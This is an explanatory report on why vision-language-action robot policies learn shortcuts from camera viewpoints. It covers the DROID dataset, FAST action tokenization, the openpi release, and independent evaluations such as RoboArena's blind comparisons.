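In the theoretical argument, the factors that vary between recordings fall into two groups. The factors $u$, such as the instruction and the position of the object, determine the right action, while the factors $v$, such as the camera viewpoint and the background, do not. If $u$ and $v$ are correlated in the training data, a policy can take a shortcut and use $v$ in place of $u$. If they are independent, $v$ carries no information about the task, so the policy cannot use this shortcut.

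Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large parts, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each part. Xing and colleagues measure the correlation across the whole dataset with the normalised mutual information:

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

The entropy $H$ measures, in bits, how varied a factor is. A factor with one value has an entropy of 0, and one with four equally common values has an entropy of 2. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits of information that knowing one factor gives about the other. The ratio runs from 0, when the factors are independent, to 1, when each determines the other.

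Now suppose the two parts share no viewpoints and no instructions. The argument then takes three steps:

- Seeing the viewpoint reveals which part a recording came from. That is one bit of information about the instruction, and there is no more to learn because the factors are independent within each part. So $I(u,v) = 1$.
- The entropy of each factor over the whole dataset is its average entropy within the two parts, plus one bit for which part it is.
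- Let $C_{\text{diversity}}$ be the sum of the four entropies within the parts (two factors in each of two parts). Then $H(u)+H(v) = C_{\text{diversity}}/2 + 2$, and

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4}$$

If each part has one viewpoint and one instruction, $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is 0 and the correlation is 1. If each part has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions, $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is 8 and the correlation falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals which part a recording came from, but that leaves four possible instructions, so a policy has to use the words to choose among them.

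For parts that overlap, the paper derives an upper limit:

$$\bar{I}(u,v) \le \frac{4-C_{\text{interleave}}}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4-C_{\text{interleave}}}$$

$C_{\text{interleave}}$ measures the overlap between the parts. It is the sum, over each factor and each part, of the fraction of recordings whose value appears in both parts, so it runs from 0 to 4. If half the recordings in each part have shared viewpoints and half have shared instructions, it equals 2, and the limit in the example with four of each is one fifth instead of one third.

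This limit does not hold in general, because the proof drops a term that is zero only when the shared values are equally common in both parts. Suppose both parts contain viewpoints A and B and instructions C and D, but the first uses A 90% of the time and C 90% of the time, while the second uses B 90% of the time and D 90% of the time. The formula gives a limit of 0 because both parts contain the same viewpoints and instructions. But 82% of the recordings from viewpoint A carry instruction C, and the true correlation is 0.32. Adding a few recordings of each missing combination is therefore not enough to remove a shortcut, because the proportions also matter.

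*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment with such a partial correlation. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. The two movements were equally common in the training data, but each occurred more often with one background colour. Against the white background, which usually went with horizontal pulling, the policy often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations causing the failures and rebalanced the data.

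Xing and colleagues also suggest why policies rely on images more than words. In a simple linear model whose weights start at zero, the first training step adjusts the weight on each factor in proportion to how strongly that factor varies with the correct action. Moving two groups of viewpoints twice as far apart roughly doubles the adjustment for viewpoint. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more between parts of the dataset than instructions do, because most instructions ask for similar things, such as picking up or opening something. Early training would therefore adjust the weights on the image more. Real policies are much more complicated, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

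### Swapping the pairs on a real robot

To test the idea on a real robot, the team fine-tuned π0 on recordings from a single arm with two cameras. Every recording from the left camera (viewpoint A) came with the instruction to put a bag of tissues on a plate (instruction C), and every recording from the right camera (viewpoint B) came with the instruction to put a bag of snacks on the plate (instruction D). Both bags were always on the table, and there were 20 demonstrations of each pairing of viewpoint and instruction.

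A policy that ignored the instruction and always moved the tissues when the image came from the left camera would match every one of these demonstrations, so it would score as well on the training objective as a policy that follows the instruction. Swapping the pairs would distinguish the two. Given the snack instruction and the left camera's image, a policy that follows the instruction moves the snacks, and one that uses the shortcut moves the tissues.

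The fine-tuned π0 mostly moved the wrong bag. The researchers then tried two remedies. One added demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, recorded from both cameras. The other used an image-generation model to recreate every original recording from the other camera's viewpoint, a form of data augmentation (making altered copies of existing data).

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped pairs |
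|---|---|---|
| The two original pairs | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third task recorded from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

A person watched a video of each trial and gave it a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the right one. The table shows the average scores.

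The third task is the more interesting remedy because it did not include the test combinations. The left camera had still never shown the robot anyone moving the snacks. But each viewpoint now came with two instructions, so the viewpoint alone no longer determined what to do.

Each policy had 20 trials, ten for each of the two swapped pairs, which gives 95% Wilson intervals of 8–42%, 53–89% and 34–74% for the three success rates. The third task clearly helped and the generated images probably did, but the results don't show which remedy is better. No policy received extra demonstrations of the original pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the overlap from that of having more data. More of the same data could hardly have removed the shortcut, though, since a policy can succeed on the original pairs without using the words.

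In another test with the same kind of arm, the object was correlated with both the camera and the tablecloth. Policies fine-tuned on the original data had a shortcut score of 0.8. Digitally swapping the objects between the recorded scenes cut the score to about a quarter.

### Simulated tests

Xing and colleagues used the LIBERO simulator to vary the two faults separately. In all ten tasks, the robot had to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl's starting position and the matching instruction differed. They split the tasks into two groups with different ranges of camera viewpoints, recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, and tested each group's tasks from the other group's viewpoints. They trained a small VLA and a language-free diffusion policy from scratch, and fine-tuned π0.

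When each group had a narrow range of viewpoints, or the two ranges were far apart, all three policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together raised success rates above zero. The policies relied less on the shortcut before they became competent, so a policy that has stopped doing the wrong task can still be unable to do the right one. Increasing the number of bowl positions also helped the two policies that receive instructions, but not the diffusion policy.

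Adding variety did not always help. When the team increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, so that each viewpoint identified a single task, the small VLA's success in new combinations fell to zero.

### Training a policy to disregard appearance

Another approach changes how the policy learns from the data. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) trains a policy's vision network on sets of still images alongside ordinary imitation learning. Each set shows one arrangement of robot and objects under different cameras, lighting or clutter. The method penalises the network for representing two images of the same arrangement differently, and for representing different arrangements too similarly. Still images are easy to collect because nobody has to operate the robot while taking them.

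The team ran 20 real trials for each method, with altered cameras, lighting and clutter. Their method had about 40% higher success than plain imitation and 18% higher than augmenting the demonstrations with image generators. The workspace stayed the same, so these tests don't show that the policies would work in another building.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO test with their own policy in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. During training, five tasks appeared only from the left and five only from the right, and the test swapped the views. One version of the policy also trained on recordings with altered viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting. Another used the same recordings to learn a representation that stays the same when only the appearance changes, and based its actions on that representation.

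| Training | Success, familiar pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Did the wrong task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| With augmented data | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| With augmented data and invariance training | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The augmented data alone barely reduced the shortcut, although Xing and colleagues had found that generated viewpoints helped. A likely reason is that Kim and colleagues altered recordings from other datasets, including parts of Open X-Embodiment, so each task in the LIBERO recordings still had its own range of views. Xing and colleagues had used generated images to change the recordings that contained the correlation.

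Kim and colleagues trained a real robot arm on data that paired red targets with a left camera and blue targets with a right one. When they swapped the pairs, the arm succeeded in 30% of trials with plain imitation and 80% with invariance training. It relied on the original pairing in 47% of trials with plain imitation and in none with invariance training.

The policy still did not understand language well. In a harder version of LIBERO, it succeeded in about 70% of trials when the background or lighting changed, but in only 2.9% when the wording of the instruction changed. So a policy can learn to ignore irrelevant parts of the image without learning what the words mean.

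### Would better collection be enough?

One reply is that the problem lies in old, badly planned data, and that recording many tasks in many places would remove the correlations without any special training. The real-robot experiment offers some support, since recordings of one shared task removed the shortcut. Xing and colleagues also point out that two of the strongest policies, π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics, largely avoid Open X-Embodiment. Their developers instead collected data in which some factors stay fixed while others vary systematically. The strength of these policies is consistent with the reply, but they also differ from earlier policies in many other ways.

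Collecting more data stops a policy from exploiting a spurious correlation only if the new data breaks that correlation. Lin and colleagues visited many places and recorded one object in each. This worked because each of their policies did a single task, so a policy couldn't learn to infer the task from the place. If a team used the same method to train one policy on many tasks, with one task per home, the policy could always infer the task from the home. Visiting more homes would make this correlation harder to memorise but would not remove it. Recording several tasks in each home, and each task in several homes, would remove it.

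Yang and colleagues found that adding DROID recordings to ordinary imitation learning did little for performance from new camera positions. Success was 20% on one task and 30% on another, compared with 60% and 70% when they used the same recordings for invariance training. This is weak evidence against large, varied collections because the team used only about 2,000 DROID recordings from five scenes. In their simulated tests, increasing the number of still scenes from 100 to 10,000 raised success at new viewpoints from 27% to 43%.

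The choice of model also matters. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks with different viewpoints. π0 and π0.5 took the shortcut, but SmolVLA, a much smaller model, did not. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with the one used in π0, the resulting model had the strongest tendency to take the shortcut. They then blocked parts of the networks and found that image information pulled every model they examined this way towards the shortcut in its early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrected this in later layers. A model trained on data with a perfect correlation therefore can take a shortcut, but does not always do so.

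These experiments use small datasets with deliberately perfect correlations, which makes the effect easy to see but probably larger than it would be in a large collection. In nearly all robot data, though, the words vary far less than the images, because a recording contains hundreds of images and movements but usually only one instruction.

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) addressed this imbalance by first training the movement-producing part of the network on images alone, then adding the instructions. In simulated pick-and-place tests with unseen objects in unseen environments, this raised the success rate from 34% to 58% with the same network design. On a real robot, after fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 28 of 40 trials with unseen objects, containers and environments, compared with 16 of 40 for π0.5. The simulated comparison isolates the effect of the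 training method better, because the two real-robot policies also differed in design and pre-training data. Recording in more homes would not correct the imbalance unless the collectors also gave more varied instructions in each home.

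## DROID: robot data from many buildings, and the policies trained on it

A policy trained on pooled datasets can infer the task from how the laboratory looks, partly because each laboratory had its own robot. An alternative is to record several tasks in each of many places with the same type of robot. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) did this for *DROID* (Distributed Robot Interaction Dataset), using 18 copies of one robot at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe. Over twelve months, 50 people recorded about 76,000 successful demonstrations, or 350 hours, in 52 buildings.

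### One robot on a rolling desk

Every institution built the same set-up. A Franka Panda, a common research arm with seven joints, has a two-fingered gripper and sits on a height-adjustable desk with wheels. Two cameras on tripods attached to the desk film the scene, and a third sits on the robot's wrist. The operator steers the arm with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset, and a computer records 15 commands a second. The rig runs off one power cable, so a collector can wheel it into a kitchen and start work.

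Collectors began each session by moving to a new scene, ideally a cluttered one with several things to do. They positioned the cameras and typed in every task that seemed possible there. Before each demonstration, the software picked one of these tasks at random, so collectors couldn't keep recording the easy ones. It also occasionally prompted them to make a random change, such as nudging the desk, moving a camera, changing the lighting or adding objects. Collectors typically moved on after at most 100 demonstrations, or about 20 minutes of recording.

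Random picking also helps because the same scene appears in the data with several different instructions, so a policy can't work out the task from the scene alone. Crowd workers wrote the instructions later, when they labelled the finished recordings. Each recording has up to three, written independently by different people.

The headline numbers need some care. DROID has 564 scenes, but a scene is a workspace rather than a room, and the fridge, sink and stove in one kitchen can count as three. That makes about 11 scenes per building. For predicting how a policy will do in a new building, the 52 may matter more than the 564. The 86 "tasks" are distinct verbs, so picking up a cup and picking up a sponge count as one task. Khazatsky and colleagues applied the same definitions to earlier datasets:

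| Dataset | Demonstrations | Verbs | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Google) | 130,000 | 2 | 2 |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,100 | 82 | 24 |
| Open X-Embodiment (pooled) | 1.4 million | 217 | 311 |
| DROID | 76,000 | 86 | 564 |

DROID is about the same size as BridgeData V2 and has about as many verbs. What it adds is places.

### The first experiments used demonstrations from the test scene

Khazatsky and colleagues tested whether DROID helps a robot learn a particular task in a particular place. They chose six tasks in four locations, including closing a waffle maker in a laboratory and cooking lentils in an author's kitchen, and recorded 50 to 150 local demonstrations of each task. They trained separate diffusion policies on the local demonstrations alone, on an even mix of those demonstrations and DROID, and on an even mix of those demonstrations and a selection from Open X-Embodiment.

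Each policy had ten trials per task in familiar conditions and ten in altered ones. The changes included extra objects on the table, a different bag of crisps and, in the kitchen, a shifted camera. Averaged over the six tasks, the policies trained with DROID beat the next best method by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and by 17 in altered ones. Each average comes from about 60 trials, so the margin of error on the difference between two averages is up to 18 points. The 22-point gain is therefore probably real, but the 17-point gain is borderline.

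The comparison with Open X-Embodiment also favours DROID for a reason unrelated to variety. The tests used the DROID robot, which matched the DROID data exactly, while most of the other data came from different arms with different cameras. On the other hand, the Open X-Embodiment selection had about 400,000 demonstrations, compared with only 40,000 in the DROID portion.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of variety. It compared policies trained with two subsets of DROID, each with 7,362 demonstrations, one from only 20 scenes and the other drawn at random from the whole range. The policies trained with the varied subset did better on altered versions of three of the tasks. The robot and the amount of data were the same, so the difference must come from the scenes or from something that varied with them, such as the objects and the people steering the robot. This result agrees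 with the pouring and pavement experiments.

None of these tests took place in an unseen environment. Some made the scene harder, for example by adding a plate to the table, but every policy had trained on demonstrations recorded at that table. Khazatsky and colleagues listed as an open question how to train policies for new scenes without any local data.

### Why nobody had yet gone without local data

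Later in 2024, a much larger model, OpenVLA, also had trouble with DROID. *OpenVLA* (2024) gave the dataset a weight of 10% in the training mixture but removed it for the last third of training to protect the final model, because accuracy in predicting DROID's movements had stayed low. The paper tested the model on the DROID robot only after fine-tuning it on demonstrations of the test tasks, and ran 30 trials per method.

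OpenVLA's developers suspected that DROID was too varied for the model's size or for the small weight they gave the dataset in training. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, a paper from Physical Intelligence, Berkeley and Stanford, blamed the way the model represents movements. OpenVLA sorts each coordinate of a movement into one of 256 bins. This worked on BridgeData V2, which has 5 commands a second, but not on DROID, which has 15.

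At high command rates, a policy that only repeats its last output can score nearly as well in training as one that has learned the task. Suppose a joint takes one second to cross ten bins. At 5 commands a second, its bin number changes by two at every step, so the policy has to learn where the joint is going. At 50 commands a second, the number changes only at every fifth step, so a policy that always repeats the previous number is right 80% of the time. Pertsch and colleagues showed this problem by training a small network to draw a smooth curve through four points. The curves were equally complicated at every sampling rate, but as the rate rose from 25 to 800 steps per curve, the error climbed steeply until the network merely copied the first value.

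This explanation fits policies that predict whole action chunks, but it fits OpenVLA only loosely, because OpenVLA predicted one step at a time and had no earlier steps in its output to copy. Both explanations could also be true. Pertsch and colleagues later fitted DROID with a model less than half the size of OpenVLA, which is evidence against the dataset needing a bigger model, but they trained on DROID alone rather than on a mixture that was one-tenth DROID.

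### How FAST turns movements into tokens

FAST (Frequency-space Action Sequence Tokenization) compresses a chunk of actions before it reaches the model, so that each token carries more information. For DROID, a chunk is one second of movement, which is 15 timesteps of seven coordinates, or 105 numbers. The method has five steps.

1. **Normalise.** Rescale each coordinate so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of its values in the training data become −1 and 1. Using percentiles stops a few extreme movements from squashing everything else into a narrow range.
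2. **Transform.** Describe each coordinate's path over the chunk as a sum of waves, using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images. For a chunk of $H$ steps with values $a_1, \dots, a_H$, the size of wave $j$ is

$$C_j = s_j \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_t \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi j (2t-1)}{2H}\right), \qquad j = 0, \dots, H-1$$

   where $s_j$ is a fixed scaling constant, usually $\sqrt{1/H}$ for $j=0$ and $\sqrt{2/H}$ for the rest. $C_0$ captures the average position, $C_1$ a slow drift from one end to the other, and higher values of $j$ capture faster wiggles.

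3. **Quantise.** Multiply each $C_j$ by 10 and round to a whole number. Small values become 0. This is where FAST loses detail, and a larger multiplier would preserve more of it at the cost of more tokens.
4. **Flatten.** Write the numbers in a single row, starting with $C_0$ for all seven coordinates, then $C_1$ for all seven, and so on. The model then predicts the overall shape of the movement before its details, which made the robots' behaviour more stable than finishing one coordinate at a time.
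5. **Compress.** Apply byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use for text, which replaces combinations that occur often with a single token. Long runs of zeros shrink to very little. The vocabulary has 1,024 tokens, which take over little-used entries in the language model's own vocabulary.

For example, if a coordinate moves steadily from 0 to 0.5 over the 15 time steps, step 3 gives 10, −6, 0, −1 and then eleven zeros, so three nonzero numbers describe the whole path. Reversing the procedure recovers every point to within about 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. The robot's computer does the same to turn the model's tokens into movements.

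The savings grow with the command rate:

| One second of data from | Commands per second | Tokens with bins | Average tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table, one arm | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts, two arms | 50 | 700 | 53 |

Pertsch and colleagues found that FAST needs roughly 30 tokens per arm for each second of movement, almost regardless of the sampling rate. This suggests that the token count reflects how complicated the movement is.

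On real robots, policies trained with FAST learned to clear a table and fold shirts, while policies trained with bins made no progress on either task. Without the fifth step, the FAST policies did worse but still beat those trained with bins. A learned compression method also worked, matching FAST on some tasks and falling behind on the more dexterous ones. So the main benefit seems to come from compressing the movements at all, and the cosine transform is a simple and effective way to do it. *ActionPiece* (2026) lists several newer methods that learn the compression from data.

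### The developers' tests in new scenes

Pertsch and colleagues used FAST to train a VLA with 3 billion weights on the 75,000 demonstrations that DROID's collectors had marked as successful. They cut the moments when the robot stood idle but made few other changes to the data. For each training example, they picked one of the two outside cameras and one of the available instructions at random. They used no information about where the cameras stood, so a user can put the camera in a new position without measuring it. Training took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

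They then ran the policy without local demonstrations or fine-tuning. The robot was the same and the kinds of task were familiar, but the table, its height, the background, the objects and the camera position were all new. They tested each policy on 17 instructions, such as "Put the marker in the cup", "Close the drawer" and "Wipe the table", with two or four trials of each, for a total of 44. They scored task progress, giving, for example, one point for picking up the right object and one for putting it in the right place.

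Physical Intelligence later reran the same set of tasks for *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). The FAST policy scored 0.45, the original flow-matching π0 scored 0.49, and a new method scored 0.55, each ±0.09. If the scoring rules had not changed, the FAST policy completed a little under half of the steps on average. That is far from reliable, but much better than a policy could do by luck in a scene it had never encountered.

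The rerun also makes it doubtful that FAST in particular was essential. In the original test, π0 with flow matching scored lower than the FAST version because it often didn't follow the instruction. In the rerun it scored slightly higher, though the error margins overlap so much that the order of the three policies is uncertain. Flow matching doesn't turn actions into tokens, so a policy can learn from DROID without a good tokenizer. A VLA pre-trained on web data and a training method that can handle fast movements may be enough, and FAST was one of the first such methods.

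*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* later used FAST tokens only in training. It attributes π0's trouble with instructions to the flow-matching part of the model, which produces the movements. That part starts from random weights and disturbs the pre-trained language model as it learns. The new method trains the language model to predict FAST tokens and stops the flow-matching part's corrections from reaching it. The robot then moves using flow matching alone, which avoids generating tokens one by one.

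Pertsch and colleagues also tested the FAST policy at Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Washington. In various scenes there, it picked up and placed objects, opened and closed cupboards, and turned on taps. It reached for the handles of some microwave and dishwasher doors but failed to open them. The team did not measure success rates, so the tests show that the policy can work on these campuses but not how often it does.

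The three universities where the policies were tested had all helped to collect DROID. The developers describe the test scenes as unseen, and there is no reason to doubt this, but a new counter on a campus that appears in the training data is an easier test than a new building in a new city. The pavement study, by contrast, excluded all data from the areas around its test sites.

The tests also lacked a policy trained on fewer DROID scenes, so they don't show how much the number of buildings contributed to the results. They do show that data from 52 buildings, together with web pre-training, was enough for modest competence in new scenes. DROID's only direct evidence on the effect of more buildings is the earlier comparison between 20 scenes and many, where every policy also had local demonstrations.

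### The public release

In February 2025, Physical Intelligence (2025) released the code and weights of π0 in a public repository called openpi. The release included general versions of π0 and π0-FAST, which the company expected people to use mainly for fine-tuning. In its own experiments, 1 to 20 hours of data had been enough to fine-tune π0 to a variety of tasks.

It also included versions of both models already trained on DROID, which anybody with the DROID robot could run by typing an instruction. The company said these were the first models to follow instructions successfully in entirely new environments on that robot. It supported this with videos from collaborators at several institutions, including the University of Montreal and KAIST in South Korea, which had both contributed to DROID. It also warned that π0 "may or may not work for you". The release allowed other laboratories to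 test the policies in rooms that the developers had not chosen.

Physical Intelligence added instructions for training on the full dataset to its *openpi* repository in June 2025, and added π0.5 in September. The dataset takes up 1.8 terabytes, which is manageable for a university laboratory. Physical Intelligence's *DROID Policies in openpi* recommends the DROID version of π0.5 as the company's strongest policy for this robot, based on an outside benchmark. In the company's experience, the policy can pick up and place objects on a table in a wide range of rooms, camera positions and lighting. It will fail at more complex manipulation, and the company advises users who run into trouble to rearrange the scene to make the task easier.

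### What the shared set-up holds constant

DROID and all of these tests use the same arm, gripper and control system. This probably helped the policies a good deal. Unlike in Open X-Embodiment, a command means the same thing on every robot, and all the robots look alike, so a policy can use its capacity to learn the differences between rooms. But the tests don't show whether it could work in a new room with a different arm.

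Camera positions vary more than the robot arm does in DROID. Khazatsky and colleagues counted 1,417 outside viewpoints, which gives a policy trained on the data some preparation for unfamiliar angles. But the outside cameras always stand on the desk beside the robot, and the policy always receives one outside view and one wrist view. *DROID Policies in openpi* tells users to check that all the relevant objects are visible from the chosen camera, so before each trial a person, rather than the robot, makes sure the view is adequate.

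The desk limits the tasks too. A collector can roll it to a new spot between sessions, but the robot can't move its own base, so no task requires it to cross a room. The average demonstration lasts about 17 seconds, which is long enough to put a stapler in a drawer but not to clean up after dinner. DROID therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a fixed arm of a familiar type can attempt short tasks within its reach in rooms that are new to it. Users can start from the released models for a different robot or a longer task, but they still have to record demonstrations.

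## Outside tests of robot policies in new scenes

A developer who chooses the room, the objects and the wording of the instructions for a test may unintentionally choose conditions that suit the policy. Once Physical Intelligence's DROID policies were public, outsiders could run their own tests. One group improvised hundreds of trials in a single kitchen. Others built public rankings, which compare many policies but are easy to mistake for success rates.

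### Improvised tests in a kitchen

GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* describes more than 300 trials of π0-FAST-DROID at the University of Pennsylvania. The team ran the standard DROID set-up in a kitchen with varied objects, backgrounds and lighting, without tuning anything for the room. They improvised tasks, moved the cameras and looked for cases that would make the policy fail.

These trials are therefore not a sample from any defined set of tasks, and the team warns that they are not a comprehensive evaluation. The team also acknowledges cherry-picking six of the successes on the page. The kitchen workspace was new to the policy, but the policy may have been trained on data from the same campus, since University of Pennsylvania professor Dinesh Jayaraman is a co-author of DROID.

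The policy usually did something sensible, even when it did not finish the task. It picked up a transparent plastic bottle and dropped it into a small cup. It found a yellow toy fish on a colourful board game and kept working while people walked about behind the robot. It could also pour water from a metal jug and pick up several toys in turn.

The team considers it a major advance that a downloaded policy manages "20 - 50 % success on simple tasks" in a new place. That range is a rough impression, not an average calculated over the 300 trials. It is roughly in line with the developers' own test, in which the policy completed a little under half of the steps.

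The team also gives success rates for some of the failures:

| Instruction | What went wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Pour water from teapot into bowl" | The policy could not handle an unfamiliar glass teapot | 0% |
| "Pick the black box on the white box" | The background was unfamiliar | 0% |
| "Close the right cabinet door" | The policy could not work the door of a toy cabinet | 0% |
| "Pour coffee bean into the grinder" | The policy could not work with the espresso machine | 0% |
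| "Pour water into the pot" | The robot picked up the pot instead of the water bottle | 20% |
| "Place the can into the tray" | The robot misjudged the can's position relative to the tray | 30% |

With 300 trials spread over so many tasks, each success rate probably comes from only a few attempts. The team's explanations are guesses, and some are hard to reconcile with the successes. For example, the team attributes a failure in one task to an unfamiliar background, but the policy succeeded with the board game.

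Across tasks, the robot often did not lift an object high enough to clear the rim of a container, and pushed the container along instead. Adding "up 10cm" to the instruction did not help. The policy receives small images from uncalibrated cameras and no depth measurements, so it has to estimate heights from appearance. It also has no touch sensing or safety limits, and the robot sometimes hit or squeezed people's hands. The robot froze partway through some tasks.

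### Wording and nonsense

The same task could succeed or fail depending on how the team worded the instruction. When they typed "Close the toilet" in front of a toy toilet, the arm wandered and never succeeded. With "Close the white lid of the toilet", it succeeded every time. The longer version names the part to move and its colour, which may help the model find it in the image. The team recommends plain instructions with a verb and an object, and camera angles that show the object clearly.

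Sensitivity to phrasing makes any single success rate harder to interpret. A user who tries five phrasings and keeps the best will report a higher rate than one who types the first instruction that comes to mind, as someone at home would, even with the same robot in the same room.

The team also typed a long string of random letters, and the arm picked up marker pens. When they typed "xxx", it repeatedly reached for blocks. Marker pens make up about 17% of the objects in DROID, and the team suggests that the policy defaults to familiar objects when the instruction is meaningless. The demonstrations include no examples of declining a task, so the policy will probably move whatever the input. Unlike some of the models in LIBERO-PRO, though, this policy did use the instruction when it could interpret it.

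### RoboArena's blind comparisons

Three hundred trials in one kitchen show how robot policies can behave, but not which of several policies works best across many places. Institutions can't easily run every policy on the same tasks and scenes, because nobody can reproduce the same lighting, camera angles and table in seven laboratories.

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) standardise only how policies are compared. An evaluator with a DROID robot requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random. The evaluator then arranges any scene, writes any instruction, and runs both policies one after the other from starting conditions that match as closely as possible. Atreya and colleagues call the comparison double-blind because the policies run on remote computers and the evaluator has only their network addresses, so doesn't know which policies they are.

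After both runs, the evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one did better, and explains why in a sentence or two. Both policies run in the same scene, so a hard task affects both, and the next comparison can take place in a room in another country.

The first round included 612 comparisons at seven universities. It covered seven policies, which were all the public policies known at the time to work on DROID robots in new environments without further training. For each comparison of two policies, the evaluators also ran the other five on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs.

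RoboArena is not entirely independent of the policies it tests, because Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine co-wrote both the FAST and RoboArena papers. However, its evaluations are blind and spread over seven universities, which makes it difficult for any one person to favour a policy.

### From preferences to a ranking

The simplest way to turn preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

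$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

If A and B are equally strong, A beats B with probability one half. The odds of A beating B are $e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$, so they depend only on the difference in strength. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded preferences most probable.

Suppose evaluators prefer A to B in 15 of 20 comparisons and B to C in 20 of 30, and A and C are never compared. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so $\theta_A-\theta_B = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\theta_B-\theta_C = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The difference between A and C is 1.79, which gives odds of 6 to 1, so the model predicts that evaluators would prefer A to C about 86% of the time. If A and C are compared and the results differ from this prediction, the fitted strengths shift to a compromise between the direct and indirect results.

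Elo, the system behind chess ratings, uses the same formula but updates the ratings after each comparison. Suppose the current ratings give A a 75% chance of winning. If A wins, its rating rises by a quarter of a fixed step, and if it loses, its rating falls by three quarters of the step. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, which puts A 191 points ahead of B and 311 ahead of C.

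Bradley–Terry assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, but RoboArena's evaluators choose different tasks each time. If a task is trivial or impossible for both policies, the result says almost nothing about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore add hidden categories of task:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nu_t \, q_{A,t}\,(1-q_{B,t}), \qquad q_{i,t} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i+\psi_{i,t}-\tau_t)}}$$

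Here $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in category $t$, $\tau_t$ is the category's difficulty, and $\psi_{i,t}$ is an adjustment for policies that are unusually good or bad at that kind of task. $q_{i,t}$ is the chance that policy $i$ solves a task in category $t$. A wins when it solves the task and B doesn't, and a further term allows for ties. If A solves 70% of the tasks in a category and B solves 40%, A wins outright with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and B with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If they solve 98% and 97%, those probabilities fall to about 0.03 and 0.02, and nearly every comparison is a tie.

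The model infers the categories from the preferences alone. By default it uses 60 categories, which gives it over 500 parameters to fit to 612 comparisons. Penalties pull the strengths and adjustments towards zero to stop the model from fitting noise.

Atreya and colleagues checked the rankings against the average progress scores over all 4,284 runs. Their model's ranking matched the scores most closely, ahead of Bradley–Terry and Elo. All three matched better than the 44-trial test that Pertsch and colleagues had used for FAST. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favours RoboArena, though, because the progress scores come from the same tasks as the preferences, and partly from the same runs. A ranking from any other set of tasks would probably match the scores less well.

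### What the first comparisons found

π0-FAST-DROID was the strongest of the seven policies. Policies that compressed movements into tokens generally beat those that used flow matching, and the policy that sorted movements into bins did worst. Physical Intelligence's rerun of its own test had left the order of π0 with FAST and π0 with flow matching in doubt. RoboArena supports the original order, with far more trials and tasks that the developers mostly did not choose.

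The evaluators' notes suggest why. The token-based policies followed instructions more precisely, which helped them pick up and place named objects. The flow-matching policies moved well when sliding or wiping something, but often lagged when they had to act on a particular object.

All seven policies handled varied camera angles, lighting and backgrounds fairly well. They were more reliable at direct tasks, such as pushing something or putting it in a container, than at using tools, manipulating cloth or following several steps. π0-FAST-DROID moved even when told to "do absolutely nothing".

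The results show that this kind of policy works some of the time on tasks and scenes created by many different people. Like the developers' own results, they can't show how much the variety of places in the DROID data helped, because all seven policies trained on that same data. Evaluators also choose their own tasks and often set up several scenes in the same room by changing the tablecloth or camera position, so there are more scenes than unseen rooms.

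### Newer leaders and policies that predict video

By June 2026, newer policies had taken the top places on RoboArena. Spirit AI, a start-up in Hangzhou, announced a score of 1,924 for its Spirit v1.6, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Two NVIDIA policies, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and DreamZero, had 1,881 and 1,763. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, evaluators would prefer Spirit v1.6 to Cosmos3-Nano-Policy in about 56% of comparisons, and to DreamZero in about 72%.

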